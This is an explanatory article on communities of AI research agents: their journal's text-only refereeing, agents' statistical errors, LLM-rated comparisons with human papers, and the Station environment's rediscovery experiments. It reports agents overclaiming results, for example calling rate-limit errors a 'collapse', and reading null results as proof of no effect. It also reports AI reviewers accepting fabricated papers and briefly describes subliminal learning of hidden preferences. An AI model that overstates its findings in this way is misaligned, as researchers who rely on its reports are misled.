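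Three submissions are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that such faults were common. If only one submission in ten were faulty, three random ones would all be faulty once in a thousand times. (The three may not have been a random sample, of course. Agents in the same laboratory could have copied the same bad habit.)

### Referees who see only the text

The journal's ordinary referees read only the paper. Given 16 drafts with a flaw, they caught it in 11, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

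Suppose half of the drafts that reach a journal are flawed and half are corrected. The chance that a draft is flawed, given that a referee has objected, is

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{11/16}{11/16 + 10/16} \approx 0.52$$

So the objection moves the editor from 50% to 52%, which is almost no information.

The corrected drafts disclosed the limitation, and the referees used the disclosure as grounds for objection. The agent editor said that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". This also gives authors a reason to hide weaknesses, because admitting one makes the paper less impressive and leaves the risk of an objection nearly the same.

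The referees' comments were still useful as leads. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the authors' deposited data. Tests of major criticisms overturned the headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and tests of minor ones did so in 24 of 120 (20%). The referees could often guess where a study might fail and roughly how seriously, but the tests were needed to find out whether it had.

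The Carnegie Mellon audit found the same contrast in a different set of papers. According to 2026 figures cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), the auditor's accuracy was 53.7% with the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the logs and code. The paper also cites BadScientist, a test in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers under the conditions most favourable to the fabricator.

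Adding more text-only judges is unlikely to fix this. The society's researchers tried 21 configurations of such judges, and all failed a basic sanity check that used text with its words scrambled. Many agents also ran on the same family of models and shared blind spots. A script partly solves the problem because its result doesn't depend on the opinion of the model that wrote it, but an agent still has to think of the right script.

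### "No effect" and "no evidence of an effect"

Running code didn't help the agents much in interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, the agents treated a non-significant difference as proof that no effect existed.

An example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose an old training method answers 60% of 50 questions correctly, and a new one answers 70% of another 50. The standard error of the difference is

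$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.095$$

or 9.5 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 29. The difference is not significant, but the new method could easily be much better. The honest conclusion is that 50 questions were too few. To claim that the method makes no difference, the agent would need enough questions to rule out any gain worth having.

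If each study has one abstract, about 40% of the archive contains this error. The error matters more here than in a normal collection of papers because most of the society's studies reported that their main hypothesis had not held up. A reader could trust every number in the archive and still form hundreds of false beliefs about what doesn't work.

The journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. In another case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors and described the plot as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A model's provider returns these errors when it receives too many requests.

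### Two language models compare agents with people

The researchers matched 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months. They removed the authors' names and had the full texts rated from 1 to 10.

| Quality rated | Agents' average minus humans' average |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (how well claims fit the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail for reproducing the work | +1.27 |
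| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents had produced more rigorous research than humans. That is a fair summary of the scores, but the scores came from two Gemini models that read only the text. If these models give higher scores for tidy methods sections and long lists of caveats, they would favour the agents.

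The score for claim calibration is especially hard to accept at face value. The agents misread null results in hundreds of abstracts, and referees at their own journal objected to overclaiming in most submissions. Human preprints may be just as bad, or the referees may have objected too readily. The Gemini models may also have rewarded cautious wording even when the conclusions didn't follow.

The overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly lower than the human ones, but not significantly so. The comparison is therefore better evidence for that procedure than for large communities of agents. The procedure could also explain part of the pattern in the table, since a careful replication is rigorous but not very novel.

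### Continual learning

The gap in novelty looks small in those ratings but much larger in a second comparison. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means training a model on new material without losing what it has already learned. The researchers compared the agents' 125 core studies on it with 166 human papers that major conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

| | Agents' studies | Human papers |
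|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies went no further than diagnosing a problem in a test the agents had built. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

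The comparison is unfair to the agents because conferences select for novelty, while the agents' studies had passed no such filter. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If every conference accepted only 32% of submissions, as ICLR did, and no rejected paper introduced anything new, the share among all submissions would still be 0.32 × 90% ≈ 29%. Many rejected papers also propose new methods, so the human figure must be a good deal higher.

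The large population doesn't seem to have helped the agents build on one another's work. Their chains of citations were no deeper than expected from a random baseline. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. AgentRxiv's laboratories did improve when they could read earlier papers, but they were all working on a single benchmark. Copying and adjusting the current leader is a reasonable strategy in that setting, but a poor one when nobody knows yet which question is worth asking.

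### Station: rooms, ticks and descendants

Station's designers tried to deal with this crowding. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) introduced Station as an environment without a central coordinator and first tested it on problems with an explicit score. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports that Station later produced new results on five mathematical problems, including an improved lower bound for a problem of Paul Erdős. In October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) adapted Station to research questions without a score.

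Station is a text environment whose rooms each allow different actions. In the Research Center, an agent describes an experiment in ordinary language, and OpenAI's Codex writes and runs the code. In the Archive Room, agents read and submit papers, which an automated reviewer must accept. Agents also send private messages in the Mail Room and post half-finished ideas in a public forum. Time passes in ticks, and each agent gets one response per tick.

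A run starts with three Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents and one GPT-5.5 agent, and lasts 300 ticks. Each agent has a role that describes a style of research, such as analytical or creative. It works alone for its first 20 ticks so that it forms its own ideas before reading the others'. It must leave after at most 150 ticks, but a successor can take over its name and private notes. The departing agent can also write the successor's role. Agent Laboratory's PhD student has far less continuity, because the program erases its memory after every stage.

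The October version adds two devices against giving up too early:

- **The Supervisor.** A GPT agent that has already published a paper takes this role and can then no longer run experiments or publish. It makes every other agent submit a proposal and stick to it for at least 60 ticks. It must not suggest research directions, and its prompt states that it is "not a project manager, a principal investigator, a research director".
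- **Meta Reflection.** Every 50 ticks, an agent must stop and review its own work as if it were an outside expert. GPT-5.5 writes the review, whichever model the agent normally uses.

Kirgis and colleagues had watched an agent reject six approaches within 14 hours. The Supervisor counters that habit, but it will sometimes force an agent to continue with a bad idea for a fifth of the run.

### Rediscovering three conference papers

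Du and Chung gave agents the main questions from three papers that ICLR had selected for talks, but not the answers or internet access. Before the runs, they split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 smaller discoveries. At the end, Codex combined the agents' work into a report, and GPT-5.5 checked which of these discoveries the report stated and supported with evidence. A researcher who had co-written one of the papers checked six reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with GPT-5.5's verdict on 64 of 66 points.

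One paper examines whether a program that learned a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error makes internal plans. A second looks for simple structure in the outputs of language models, and a third studies how recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, retain and lose information.

| Question | Station | Codex with helper agents | The AI Scientist v2, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
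| Planning in a puzzle game | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station's large lead might be misleading for several reasons. Chung is a co-author of the planning paper, so one of Station's designers knew that answer in detail. Some of the models may also have seen that paper in training. Leaving the paper out lowers Station's average to 56%, but the best rival still reaches only 22%.

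Station's lead also doesn't come from a bigger budget. Its rivals had at least as much experiment time, on average. Codex used fewer tokens over a whole run, but Station's reports already averaged 61.2% after 100 ticks, when Station had used about as many tokens as Codex in most cases.

That last figure casts some doubt on the idea that persistence is what makes Station work, because the remaining 200 ticks added only 1.5 points. When Du and Chung removed both new devices, the score on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. With three runs in each condition, this is decent evidence that the devices help. But even the reduced version scored about three times as high as the best rival, so most of the advantage comes from something else. It could be the mix of models, the isolation of new agents, the shared papers or the way Codex wrote up the results. Du and Chung do not attribute the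 advantage to the lack of a central coordinator, because the systems differ in too many other ways.

The agents did best on the first step of each investigation. In the planning task, they made 99% of the discoveries about which future moves one can read from the program's internal state, compared with 60% of those about changing its plans by altering that state. In the language-model task, they recovered all of the basic structure and 19% of its possible uses.

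### Findings without an answer key

Two further tasks had no hidden paper. In one, on hallucination in models that describe images, the agents found that halving the output of one component in the last two layers raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. When Du and Chung repeated this on 1,000 new examples, the same model improved by only 0.8 points, from 88.4% to 89.2%. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 points, so the effect seems real, but it was much smaller for the original model than the agents' own test had suggested.

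The other task was subliminal learning, in which a model that has acquired a preference for cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model acquires the same preference by training on them. The training changes a small add-on to the second model. The agents found that the preference transferred best with a medium-sized add-on, and human researchers independently reported the same pattern. A later analysis showed that the pattern disappears when the learning rate is adjusted for each size and there is enough data. The agents and the human researchers had apparently made the same mistake, so agreement with a human paper is weaker evidence that a result is true than it seems.

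The agents went further than the human paper by finding that training only the early layers restored the transfer when a large add-on had failed. Du and Chung confirmed this for five animals. The preference for eagles, for example, rose from 3% to 65%. They did not also adjust the learning rate, so the reason this works remains unclear.

### Do the two studies agree?

The agents in the two systems showed much the same weakness in judgement. A co-author of the planning paper rated 24 of the Station agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mainly because the proposals dwelt on minor details. The society's agents likewise produced many careful diagnoses of problems that led to no method.

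Du and Chung gave Station's agents questions that experienced researchers had already found fruitful, along with the trained models and tools to study them, which helps explain Station's high scores. The society's agents received topics and had to find the questions themselves. The expert's ratings suggest that Station's agents, though good at studying the questions they were given, would be bad at finding their own.

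Neither study measures whether a community beats the same number of agents working alone with the same resources. *Research City*, an even larger project, hasn't settled this either. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes about ten thousand agents. Principal investigators among them compete for computing time by writing proposals. Sceptic agents can win grants to replicate or refute other results, and they never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check.

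One of its laboratories reported that enlarging a small trained language model reaches the same quality as training a large one from scratch, with about 30% less computing. Other laboratories tested the claim separately and got different answers, so the human who runs the city has announced funding for a study to resolve it. That is better than filling a shared server with papers that repeat the first number, but the comparison with unorganised agents on an equal budget is still only planned.
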